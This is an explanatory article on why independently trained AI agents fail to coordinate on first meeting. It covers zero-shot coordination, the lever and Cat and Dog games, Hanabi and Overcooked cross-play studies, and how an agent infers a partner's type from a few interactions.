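# Miscoordination among AI agents that cannot learn from past interactions

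## Coordinating with an agent one has never met

Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to reach a shared goal because their behaviours are incompatible. For example, two drivers who meet head-on on an unmarked road both want to pass safely. They will if both keep right or both keep left, but they will collide if one keeps right and the other keeps left. The collision would happen because they chose different solutions, not because either driver had a bad aim or poor control of the car.

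People normally learn how to coordinate from experience. Someone who has driven in a country for a day knows which side of the road its drivers use. Artificial agents (software systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal) may have no such experience. Self-driving cars from two manufacturers can meet once at a narrow bridge and never again, and programs from two companies can end up on the same task with no record of each other. Researchers have reduced the problem to a few very small games, which they can work through by hand to calculate fairly exactly how much the missing experience would help.

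### Shared goals, separate policies

The usual setting is the common-interest game, in which all agents receive the same payoff, so any failure is a failure to coordinate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that two agents who want the same prize do not qualify if only one can have it; they must win or lose together, as teammates do. Humans rarely meet this condition exactly, since a player who wants the team to win may also want to score the winning point. AI agents can meet it, because a designer can give them all the same objective. Hammond and colleagues think the most likely case in practice is a single owner who deploys several agents on one job. They also include agents with different owners whose goals nearly coincide. For example, each of two self-driving cars might gain a little by getting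 ahead of the other, but both would lose far more in a crash.

An agent's policy is its complete rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, including in situations that never arise. J(a, b) is the average payoff when one agent follows policy a and its partner follows policy b. In a common-interest game, agents miscoordinate to the extent that their J falls short of the highest attainable value. Often several pairs of policies reach this maximum. A convention is one of several equally workable ways of acting together, and it works only if everyone follows it. Keeping right and keeping left on the road are both conventions.

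Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with its own training partners. Cross-play means testing it with partners that someone else developed independently. Suppose one laboratory trains the pair (a₁, a₂), another trains the pair (b₁, b₂), and both pairs reach the highest possible score in self-play. If a₁ then plays with b₂, the cross-play score J(a₁, b₂) can be anything from the maximum to the worst outcome in the game, and the two self-play scores do not predict which it will be.

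Competitive games largely avoid this problem. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) notes that in a two-player game such as chess or poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies are interchangeable against an optimal opponent. An equilibrium strategy guarantees its payoff whatever the opponent does. Self-play could therefore produce superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker without developers having to consider which opponents the programs would face. Self-play carries no such guarantee when the other player is a partner.

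Zero-shot coordination is the task of coordinating with an independently developed partner at the first meeting. Few-shot coordination is the same task after a small number of interactions with that partner. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gave the zero-shot problem its current form. In its setup, several designers must each build an agent for games that none of them knows in advance. The designers may agree on a general training method but not on the policies it produces, and no agent receives data about how its partner behaves.

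Ad hoc teamwork, an older research problem, is the task of designing one agent to join unfamiliar teammates whose behaviour its designer does not control. The agent usually has some time to watch its teammates and adapt. Zero-shot coordination removes that time, but it assumes that the partner's designer was also preparing for strangers, which helps a good deal.

### Limited interactions as a source of failure

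Hammond and colleagues list three reasons why agents with a common goal can fail to coordinate. Their strategies may be incompatible. They may have trouble with credit assignment, because when several agents learn at once, none can easily tell whose action produced a good or bad result. Or they may have had limited interactions, so that they cannot learn from past dealings with the relevant partners or have had too few of them. Agents with limited interactions need another source of information, such as messages or a signal that all of them observe. When they must decide in a split second, or when messages would use too many resources, they cannot rely on these sources either and have to use zero-shot or few-shot coordination.

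Limited interactions cause miscoordination only when agents also have incompatible strategies. If a task has one best solution and every agent can find it, agents that have never met will do as well as long-term partners. It may therefore be more accurate to describe limited interactions as a missing chance to correct miscoordination than as a separate cause of it. They still merit a separate entry because two agents with incompatible strategies can learn to coordinate if they interact repeatedly, but not if they meet only once. Credit assignment is close to the opposite problem, since it affects agents that have plenty of interactions but learn badly from them.

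Miscoordination also differs from conflict, the term Hammond and colleagues use when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some and worse for none. If agents with identical goals can communicate freely, one can announce what it will do and the others can plan around it. The leader has no reason to lie, and the followers have no reason to deviate. If the agents' goals diverge, the leader might be bluffing.

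Progress in AI may also affect the two failures differently. According to the report, better general abilities will tend to reduce miscoordination but may worsen conflicts. The prediction about miscoordination is open to doubt, because *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable language models did not reliably coordinate better in a simple signalling game.

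Lack of individual skill is a third possible cause of failure. A car that cannot hold its lane endangers other cars even if they all share the same conventions. Self-play is a useful control for this. If two agents each score near the maximum with their own training partners but do badly with each other, lack of skill cannot be the explanation, because each has already shown that it can do the task.

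### The same option, or different roles

In the driving example both agents have to make the same choice. Other problems require them to make different ones. Hayler and colleagues built a game of this sort called Narrow Tunnel. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and must swap places, but the middle tile has room for only one of them. On each turn both choose at the same time whether to move left, move right or stay, and every turn costs the pair one point. If both try to enter the middle tile, neither moves. One agent has to go first while the other waits, and nothing in the payoffs favours either of them for either part. Getting agents in identical positions to take different roles is called symmetry breaking. (Some authors use the phrase more broadly, for any choice among interchangeable options.)

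Similarity between the agents helps in one of the two tasks and hurts in the other. If a program always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, two copies of it that see the same list of options in the same order will pick the same option. At opposite ends of the tunnel, those copies will both advance or both wait every turn. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two driverless Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other through. Such caution works well with human drivers, who take the opening. One video is only an anecdote, but it shows that two cars from the same company can deadlock.

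Agents can partly solve this problem by acting at random. Suppose they stand on either side of the middle tile and each advances with probability q. The probability that exactly one advances is 2q(1 − q), which peaks at one half when q = 0.5. At that value, it takes two turns on average for one of them to get through, one more than if they had an agreed leader. This delay is tolerable at a tunnel, where the agents can try again, but randomizing would be much less tolerable if a single clash ended the game. It also works poorly when the agents must choose the same one of many options.

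### The lever game

The lever game of Hu and colleagues shows how poorly strangers can coordinate. Two agents face the same ten levers, and each pulls one without seeing the other's choice. They receive the lever's payoff if they pull the same one and nothing otherwise. The levers have no names or numbers, so an agent can tell them apart only by their payoffs. When all ten payoffs are 1, the agents can do no better than pull at random, and their expected payoff is 0.1.

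Lowering one lever's payoff to 0.9, while leaving the other nine at 1, raises the expected payoff that two agents that have never met can achieve from 0.1 to 0.9. If both pick at random among the nine better levers, the chance that they match is 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9, so their expected payoff is about 0.11. But the tenth lever is the only one with a different payoff, so both agents can identify it without any agreement, and they receive 0.9 if both pull it.

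Standard game theory alone does not determine which lever the agents should pull. Pulling the same lever is an equilibrium whether it is one of the nine or the odd one, because neither agent can gain by switching alone. Choosing among equilibria is an old difficulty, known as the equilibrium selection problem. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer was the focal point, an option that stands out, so that agents choose it because they expect others to choose it. His example was two friends who have lost each other in New York and must guess where to meet. Treutlein and colleagues observe that such answers rely on information outside the payoffs, namely what places and customs already mean to people. The 0.9 lever stands out by its payoff alone, so agents can choose it even if they have no places or customs in common.

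Ordinary self-play will not find the lever that strangers can identify, because partners that train together can settle on one of the other nine and get the full reward of 1. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment, their self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with self-play agents from other training runs.

Treutlein and colleagues point out that the odd lever is right only if the partner reasons in the same way, so the choice depends on the assumption about the partner's designer. Against a population of self-play agents, each fixed on one of the other nine levers, an agent that pulls the odd lever gets nothing. The best reply is to pull one of the nine at random, for an expected payoff of 1/9.

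Let r be the probability that the partner reasons its way to the odd lever, and suppose that otherwise it pulls one of the other nine, which the agent cannot predict. Pulling the odd lever is then worth 0.9r on average, and pulling any particular one of the nine is worth (1 − r)/9. The two are equal at r = 1/9.1, or about 0.11, so the agent should pull the odd lever if r is higher than that. The objection is correct, but in this game it should change the agent's choice only if the agent is more than about 89% sure that it has a self-play partner who will pull one of the nine. With fewer levers, the threshold for r would be higher, because a random guess would succeed more often.

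### Cat and Dog

The odd lever still yields nothing if the partner pulls a different one. Some games offer a safe fallback, an action with a lower but assured payoff that does not depend on a shared convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard example, the Cat and Dog game.

A wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees an animal on her side, which is a cat or a dog with equal chance, and Bob has to work out which. Alice moves first and takes one of four actions:

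- turn on a light bulb on Bob's side, at no cost;
- leave the bulb off, also at no cost;
- remove the wall, which costs the pair 5 and lets Bob see the animal;
- bail out, which ends the game with a payoff of 1.

Bob then sees whether the bulb is on, and also sees the animal if the wall is gone. He can name an animal, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or bail out for a gain of 0.5. The two players share all payoffs.

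If Alice removes the wall, Bob only has to look at the animal and name it, and the pair scores −5 + 10 = 5. If she uses the light instead and Bob reads it correctly, the pair scores 10, because signaling carries no penalty. But "on" can mean dog and "off" cat, or the other way round. The two codes are equally good, and nothing about the bulb or the rules of the game gives Bob a reason to prefer one.

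Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice means it. If Bob names an animal, signalling is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

This exceeds the 5 from removing the wall only if p is greater than 0.75. The signal is worth 8 at p = 0.9, 2 at p = 0.6, and 0 at p = 0.5, which is less than the 1 Alice could have got by bailing out immediately. In the original experiment, Hu and colleagues trained ten self-play agents separately and matched each Alice with each Bob. About half of the pairs scored +10 and the rest −10, much like the p = 0.5 case.

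The threshold of 0.75 assumes that Bob will guess. If he bails out on seeing an ambiguous light, the pair gets only 0.5, so any chance of that raises the threshold for Alice. With one chance in five that Bob bails out, p has to exceed about 0.81 in the cases where he does guess. Bob's own threshold is lower. By the time he sees the light, the wall can no longer be removed, so he only has to compare guessing with a payoff of 0.5, and he should guess whenever his confidence is above 0.525. If both are 60 per cent sure, Bob is right to guess, but Alice should have removed the wall instead of relying on the light. It is therefore up to Alice to protect the pair, and she has to decide before Bob has done anything she could learn from.

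At a first meeting, one half is the natural starting value for p, because the two codes are symmetric and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either. Past interactions can raise p above 0.75 by supplying evidence of how Bob reads the light. Suppose that in an earlier round Alice turned on the light for a dog and then learned what Bob guessed. If he said "dog", she has some reason to use the same code again. If he said "cat", the round went badly, but she can reverse the code next time. Either answer improves her chances, provided that Bob keeps to his reading. The history must include rounds in which she used the light, however. After ten rounds in which Alice removed the wall every time, the pair would have earned 50 points, but she would still have no idea how Bob reads the light.

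## How separately trained agents acquire incompatible conventions

In the Cat and Dog game, Bob may already have a fixed interpretation of the light when he first meets Alice. Agents in coordination research mostly acquire such habits through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a training program makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. In self-play, both partners learn at once, so each adapts to whatever the other happens to be doing. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) write in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that standard self-play methods still typically lead to arbitrary conventions that work within the training group and fail outside it.

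### From a random start to a fixed code

A cut-down version of Cat and Dog shows how this happens. Suppose that Alice can only turn the light on or leave it off, and that Bob must name an animal. Let x be the probability that Alice turns the light on for a dog, minus the probability that she turns it on for a cat. Let y be the probability that Bob says "dog" when the light is on, minus the probability that he says it when the light is off. Both numbers lie between −1 and 1. At x = 1 Alice uses "on" for dog, at x = −1 she uses it for cat, and at x = 0 her light carries no information. With 10 points for a right answer and −10 for a wrong one, the average payoff is

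J = 10xy.

A pair begins training with x and y close to zero. Their values depend on the random seed, a number the program uses to generate the agents' initial settings and the chance events of training. Suppose x = 0.02 and y = −0.01, so that Alice leans slightly towards "on" for dog and Bob towards "on" for cat. Bob then has a reason to raise y to match Alice, while Alice has a reason to lower x to match Bob. Since Alice's lean is stronger, Bob changes faster (if both learn at the same rate), and y becomes positive before x becomes negative. After that, each partner's habit strengthens the other's until both numbers reach 1. If the pair had started at x = 0.01 and y = −0.02, both numbers would have reached −1 by the same process.

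Either way, the pair scores 10. The reward depends only on the product of x and y, so training cannot penalize a code for being arbitrary. That is why the separately trained pairs in the Cat and Dog experiment scored either 10 or −10, depending on whether their codes agreed. Real training is noisier, and a few lucky guesses early on could also determine which code a pair adopts.

Hu and colleagues state the general point in terms of symmetries. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of a game's situations and actions that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as exchanging "on" and "off". If both partners' policies undergo the same relabelling, their payoff stays the same:

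J(φ(a₁), φ(a₂)) = J(a₁, a₂).

Self-play therefore cannot favour a code over a relabelled version of it. But relabelling only one partner's policy can make the score, J(a₁, φ(a₂)), far lower, and an agent may face this mismatch when it meets a partner from another training run.

### Why the same method works for chess

Self-play also makes arbitrary choices in two-player zero-sum games, but they do no harm there. Suppose two laboratories find equilibria (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) of the same game, and let v be the amount the first player wins under optimal play. An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees its payoff against any opponent, so a₁ wins at least v against b₂, and b₂ loses at most v. The first player therefore wins exactly v.

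In a common-interest game, two agents are in equilibrium when neither can raise their shared score by switching strategy alone. The score J(a₁, b₂) that a₁ gets with a separately trained partner b₂ therefore cannot exceed J(a₁, a₂), but equilibrium doesn't limit how much lower it can be.

Human mistakes also have different effects in competitive and cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of each. In the competitive game, a program plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when its human opponent errs. In the cooperative game, it counts on its human partner to help it reach 8 points, but both get 1 when the partner errs. Mixed teams of people and AI agents had nonetheless done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the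 agents' individual skill, rather than any coordination with people, may account for those results.

### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Much of the early evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for each card it places, up to 25. Each player holds four or five cards and can see everyone's hand except their own.

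On each turn a player does one of three things:

- give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand and uses up one of the team's eight information tokens;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit on a stack.

Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

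A Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints in a game. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that this is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so good teams use hints to convey more than their literal content. If Alice points out a single red card in Bob's hand early in the game, he can suppose that it is playable, since she would otherwise have had little reason to mention it. Beginners make such inferences in their first game, and even a stranger to Alice can work out what she meant by considering why she gave the hint.

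Self-play agents often develop conventions that a new partner could not work out. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card, whatever its colour. The five colours are interchangeable, so a code that gives each colour its own private meaning has 5! = 120 equally good versions.

Private codes can be very efficient, so reward alone pushes agents towards them. HatBot, a hand-written program that Bard and colleagues describe, works out a recommended move for each teammate, adds up the moves' code numbers and uses modular arithmetic to turn the sum into a single hint. Each teammate can see the others' cards, so it can calculate their recommended moves and subtract their code numbers to find its own move. A program with a related encoding, which relies on every teammate knowing the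 code, averages 24.89 points in the five-player game, where the best learning agent in the study reached 16.80.

### The first cross-play experiments

Bard and colleagues trained two kinds of learning agent, ACHA for 20 billion turns and Rainbow for 100 million. For the two-player test, they took the ten best ACHA agents from 50 independent runs, added the best Rainbow agent, and had every pair play 1,000 games. Each agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. Scores dropped sharply when different agents played together, and some agents scored close to zero with every unfamiliar partner.

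The agents' habits partly explain the drop. One ACHA agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Rainbow agents, however, learned nearly the same strategy in every run. They hinted mostly at ranks, usually to indicate that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that the runs converged because the agents had similar early experience and a short memory, which limits the strategies they can represent. Separately trained agents therefore do not always acquire incompatible conventions.

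Hu and colleagues measured the gap more exactly by training 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, a leading method at the time, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Adding a side task, in which agents also had to predict whether each card was playable or safe to discard, raised the cross-play score to 17.65 but barely changed the self-play score, at 24.09, so a developer who looked only at self-play would have missed the improvement.

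Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with a published self-play agent and one with an agent trained by Other-Play, a method designed for play with unfamiliar partners. The self-play agent averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, but 9.15 with people. The teams lost all their lives in 85% of the games between this agent and people, but kept the points they had scored up to then, so the published rules would have given a lower average. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with the same group of players on the same set of decks, so the players' modest skill cannot fully explain the self-play agent's low score. The test was small, but it suggests that an agent can play well with agents trained from other seeds and still be a poor partner for people.

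Most studies measure cross-play by rerunning one laboratory's code with new seeds, although the concern is how agents from different developers will work together. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut is misleading. They wrote 22 versions of an Other-Play training program, kept the 11 that produced competent agents in a cooperative game called Yokai, and trained eight agents with each. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points when paired, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, so the choice of version made no measurable difference. The result is reassuring for that method and game, but one team wrote all the versions, and an outside developer might interpret the method's description differently or choose another method.

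The gap persisted beyond these early systems. In their later work on off-belief learning, Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 with partners from two other training runs. Hayler and colleagues also observed a gap among language models that write policies as code, without any self-play training.

### Overcooked and human partners

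Hanabi is hard partly because players must pass on information that their partners lack. Carroll and colleagues avoided this difficulty with their version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks work in a small kitchen that both can see in full. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns a shared reward of 20 points, and they make as many as they can in 400 steps.

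The five kitchens create different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in Coordination Ring, they share a looped corridor. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to different parts of the work. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a central counter is more efficient than carrying them around it, but less obvious.

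Carroll and colleagues recorded roughly 16 games between people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in two and trained a program to imitate the players in each half. One imitator served as a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. Self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the stand-in, and they struggled to match even an imitator in the same role. An agent that had trained with the stand-in scored far higher with it, so the stand-in's weak play does not explain the self-play agents' lower scores.

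Learned models of human players are only rough substitutes for people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared such models with recorded human games in three of the kitchens and found that the models did not cover the full range of human behaviour, for instance in how players divided the cooking and deliveries.

Carroll and colleagues therefore also recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the other two. This evidence is weaker than the simulation evidence. The overall advantage over plain self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) when the researchers excluded games in which people had not tried to cooperate, but just short of significance (p = 0.06) when they included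 them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed the gap by learning the agents' habits and adapting to them.

Two of those habits caused different kinds of problems. In Coordination Ring, the problem was much like that of the two drivers on an unmarked road. Self-play agents usually expected traffic to flow in one direction for a given part of the job, and they kept colliding with human partners who came the other way until the humans gave up. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot. If their human partner filled the bottom one, they waited for a soup from the top pot that never came, although they could have served from the bottom pot without any agreement.

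### Clashing conventions and unfamiliar situations

The idle cook may have failed because its training partner never used the bottom pot, so it had no practice responding when someone did. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this kind of gap in training explained their results as a whole. They thought it unlikely, because a planning program that could compute a new plan from any position also did badly with the stand-in. Much of the program's lost performance seemed to come from expecting its partner to move as efficiently as possible, when people are slower. Carroll and colleagues still allowed that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

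*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on pairs of AI agents using the Button Game, a variant of Cat and Dog in which Alice presses one of several buttons and a numbered bulb lights up on Bob's side. The bulb's number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can identify the animal without knowing Alice's habits. Ten self-play pairs nevertheless failed in cross-play, because each Bob had learned to respond only to the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all ten Alices. A low cross-play score is therefore not enough to show that two agents have incompatible conventions.

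Gessler and colleagues trained ten Overcooked agents in ordinary self-play and ten in self-play with a wider range of starting positions. To collect these positions, they had every pair of agents play together, saved every tenth situation and started later training games from the saved ones. Each agent still trained only with itself, so no two agents could agree on a convention. The table gives average scores; the gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score.

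| Kitchen | Self-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, ordinary training | Gap | Self-play, wider training | Cross-play, wider training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

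Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations, rather than incompatible strategies, caused most of the difficulty, and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. The evidence for this is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap almost vanished. Across the three kitchens with a substantial gap, wider training removed 160 of 283 points, or about 57%. Most of the gap remained in Coordination Ring, where the direction of travel matters, but this is partly because self-play scores rose too. Cross-play scores there more than doubled. All ten agents also drew on the same pool of saved positions, which may have made their habits more alike as well as more robust.

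These results do not show that the agents would coordinate equally well with people. Asymmetric Advantages had no gap between AI agents, yet Carroll and colleagues saw people and self-play agents working at different pots in this kitchen. Agents trained by the same method may agree only because they share a habit that people lack.

Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, in which wide experience is not enough. Cooks see only part of the kitchen, and in the new test kitchens only one of them can see which recipe to make. In one pair of kitchens, called Grounded Coordination, that cook can press a button to show its partner the recipe, but it takes a penalty for doing so, as Alice does for removing the wall. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Wrong deliveries lose points, and in the simpler kitchen these agents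 averaged 154 points in self-play and −55 in cross-play. Wider training raised the cross-play average only to −17. In the larger kitchen it did not help, and the average went from −12 to −16. Some mismatched agents stopped working, while others kept delivering the wrong dish.

One way to tell the two causes apart is to ask whether a single policy could do well with every competent partner. Such a policy exists in the Button Game, where Bob only has to check whether the bulb's number is odd or even. More varied training can teach him to do this without any contact with his later partners. In Cat and Dog, Alice may use either code, so no fixed reading of the light works with every partner, and more practice will not change that.

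In longer games, one cause can lead to the other. A Hanabi player who misreads a hint and plays the wrong card may put the team in a position that never came up in training, where both agents may play badly. In an extreme case, Bard and colleagues paired ACHA agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program that interprets every move as if its teammates followed its own rules. ACHA made moves that those rules exclude, and SmartBot crashed every time. Simple repairs stopped the crashes, but the team still scored zero. Neither Hanabi study measured how much of its gap came from each cause, so the fall from 23.97 to 2.52 is best read as their combined effect.

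Some OvercookedV2 kitchens have no button, and the cooks learn whether a dish was right only after delivering it. No fixed policy can coordinate with every partner in these kitchens, so a cook has to use that feedback to work out its partner's signals during the game. Gessler and colleagues tried four training methods in two such kitchens. The best cross-play averages were 6 and 23 points, while ordinary self-play agents averaged 145 and 194 with their own partners.

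## What a few interactions reveal about a fixed partner

Learning a partner's signals during the game is easiest when the partner is fixed, meaning that its policy doesn't change as the two work together. A fixed partner can still react to what it sees. Bob may say "dog" when the light is on and "cat" when it is off, as long as he always follows that rule. Most research on unfamiliar teammates is about fixed partners. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the teammates in these studies mostly follow simple hand-written rules or trained policies that have stopped learning. Partners that also adapt raise separate problems.

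### Types, evidence and the best response

Suppose an agent has a list of partner types, which are the policies it thinks its partner might be following. It gives each type a prior, the probability that the partner is of that type before the partner has done anything. Once the partner has acted, the agent calculates each type's likelihood, which is the probability that a partner of that type would have acted in this way. The two numbers give the posterior, the agent's updated probability for each type:

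P(type | history) = P(history | type) × P(type) / sum of P(history | t) × P(t) over all types t.

The agent then chooses its best response, the action with the highest expected payoff when it weights each type by its posterior probability. It can do this without deciding which type is the true one, for example when the same action is best against several types.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analyse a general version of this procedure, in which a type can be any program that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. They prove that the agent's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the partner keeps to one type, the list includes that type, and the prior gives every listed type a nonzero probability. The theorem does not establish how soon this happens, but a small example gives an idea.

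### Four observations or sixty

Suppose Bob has one of two codes for the light, each equally likely. He follows his code with probability q and otherwise does the opposite. Each action Alice sees that fits the first code multiplies the odds in favour of that code by q/(1 − q), and each action that fits the second divides them by the same factor. The odds therefore depend only on how many more of his actions fit one code than the other. If that difference is d, the odds in favour of the code with more matching actions are (q/(1 − q))ᵈ to 1. Alice needs odds of at least 99 to 1 to be 99% confident.

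If Bob follows his code 90% of the time, each one-point increase in the lead multiplies the odds by 9. A lead of 2 gives odds of 81 to 1, just short of what Alice needs, and a lead of 3 gives 729 to 1. Each observation raises the lead by 1 with probability 0.9 and lowers it by 1 with probability 0.1, so the lead grows by 0.8 per observation on average. Alice therefore needs an average of 3/0.8 = 3.75 observations, or about 4.

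If he follows it only 60% of the time, the factor is 1.5. A lead of 11 gives about 86 to 1 and a lead of 12 about 130 to 1, so she needs a lead of 12. The lead now grows by only 0.2 per observation on average, so reaching 12 takes about 12/0.2 = 60 observations.

| How often Bob follows his code | Factor per step of the lead | Lead needed for 99% | Average observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3 | about 4 |
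| 80% | 4 | 4 | about 7 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 6 | about 15 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 12 | about 60 |

The calculation slightly overstates the averages because it leaves out the few runs in which Alice first becomes sure of the wrong code. Individual runs also vary widely around the average of 60, with a standard deviation of about 36, so one such partner might reveal its code in 25 observations and another might take 100.

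Alice may not need 99% confidence, however. In Cat and Dog, she should use the light once the chance that Bob reads it correctly exceeds 0.75. If he follows his code 90% of the time, one observation is enough, because it makes her 90% sure which code he has, and the chance of a correct reading is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If he follows his code 60% of the time, the sixty observations would not change what she does. She should keep removing the wall even when she knows the code for certain, because he would still misread the light in 40% of rounds.

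### Long lists and similar types

With more types on the list, the agent has more rivals to rule out. For N equally likely types, the number of observations needed for 99% confidence is roughly

ln(99(N − 1)) / D,

where D measures how strongly an average observation favours the true type over its closest rival (the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio). Going from 2 types to 100 only doubles the number, as long as D stays the same. Making the types more alike costs far more, since the drop from 90% to 60% in the example multiplied the number of observations by 16.

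An agent can sometimes narrow down a long list of possible partners quickly. Take the 120 private colour codes in Hanabi in which each colour points to a different card. If the partner always follows its code and the agent can see which card each hint meant, learning what one colour means leaves 24 possible codes, a second colour leaves 6, a third leaves 2, and a fourth leaves one. Real lists are harder to narrow down, because a designer who adds more types will usually add some that differ only slightly from those already there.

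When two types act identically in everything the agent has seen, D is zero and more of the same evidence will not separate them. For example, two cars might be programmed to behave alike in ordinary traffic but pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance. If an ambulance appears in 1% of their interactions, there is a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance that they will not have met one together after 50 interactions. It takes about 300 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing one, and one sighting may not be enough. At the rates above, if one car follows its convention 90% of the time, the other would need about 375 interactions on average to be 99% sure which side it pulls over to. If it follows its convention 60% of the time, the other would need about 6,000.

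An agent can therefore have a long history with a partner and still have learned nothing about how it behaves in the situations that matter. After fifty smooth interactions, the agent may have good evidence that the other car keeps its lane, while its estimate of how that car reacts to ambulances has not moved from the prior. The agent can do better if the types of partner it considers link behavior in common situations to behavior in rare ones. For example, it might know that cars that keep right usually also pull over to the right. But that is knowledge about cars in general, which the agent must have had before the interactions began.

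### Ad hoc teamwork

In ad hoc teamwork, the designer tries to give an agent this sort of knowledge in advance. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that can do as well in an unplanned team as a sensible person would. They describe strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. The strangers share a goal but have had no chance to plan. They don't know who has a phone or first aid training, and they don't all speak the same language.

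Stone and colleagues' test starts with a pool of teammates, each of which can do the task well in at least one team. The tester draws a team that reaches a minimum score, removes one member at random and tries each of two new agents in its place. After many draws, the agent with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate. The other members stay as they are, because somebody else programmed them or they are old systems that nobody can change. Stone and colleagues say that if a teammate follows a fixed strategy, the agent should learn that strategy and play the best response to it. The result may still fall well short of what a better team could achieve.

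PLASTIC, a family of methods for this task, builds its list of teammate types from experience with past teammates. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) applies one version to simulated robot soccer. The agent learns a separate policy for playing with each past team. When it joins a new team, it reuses these policies instead of learning a new one, because planning a best response during the game would take too long.

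In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016) tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unknown teams on one task and 7 on another. PLASTIC relies on new teammates resembling old ones to some degree. Various independent developers had written these teammates without designing them to be alike, yet PLASTIC found enough similarity to adapt quickly. That is encouraging for soccer and similar tasks, which limit the ways competent players can behave. An arbitrary hint code has no such limits, so past partners are probably a poorer guide to it.

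### When the true partner is not on the list

The calculations so far assume that the agent's list includes the true type. If it does not, the agent can become confident in something false. Suppose Alice still believes Bob follows one of the two codes 90% of the time, but he actually ignores the light and guesses at random. Her lead then moves up or down by one with equal chance, and it reaches 3 in either direction after 9 observations on average. At that point she is more than 99% sure of a code that Bob does not follow. She starts using the light, which is worth 0 with this Bob, instead of removing the wall, which would have earned 5.

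Alice can notice the mistake by counting how often Bob departs from the code she now believes he follows. If she reached a lead of 3 after exactly 9 rounds, then 3 of his 9 actions went against that code. A partner who followed a code 90% of the time would depart from it that often in only about 5% of such runs. The posterior only measures how well the types fit relative to each other, so Alice cannot tell from it that all of them fit badly. Albrecht and colleagues therefore propose a separate statistical test, which runs during the interaction and checks whether the partner's behaviour is consistent with the assumed type. In their experiments, the test was accurate and required little computation.

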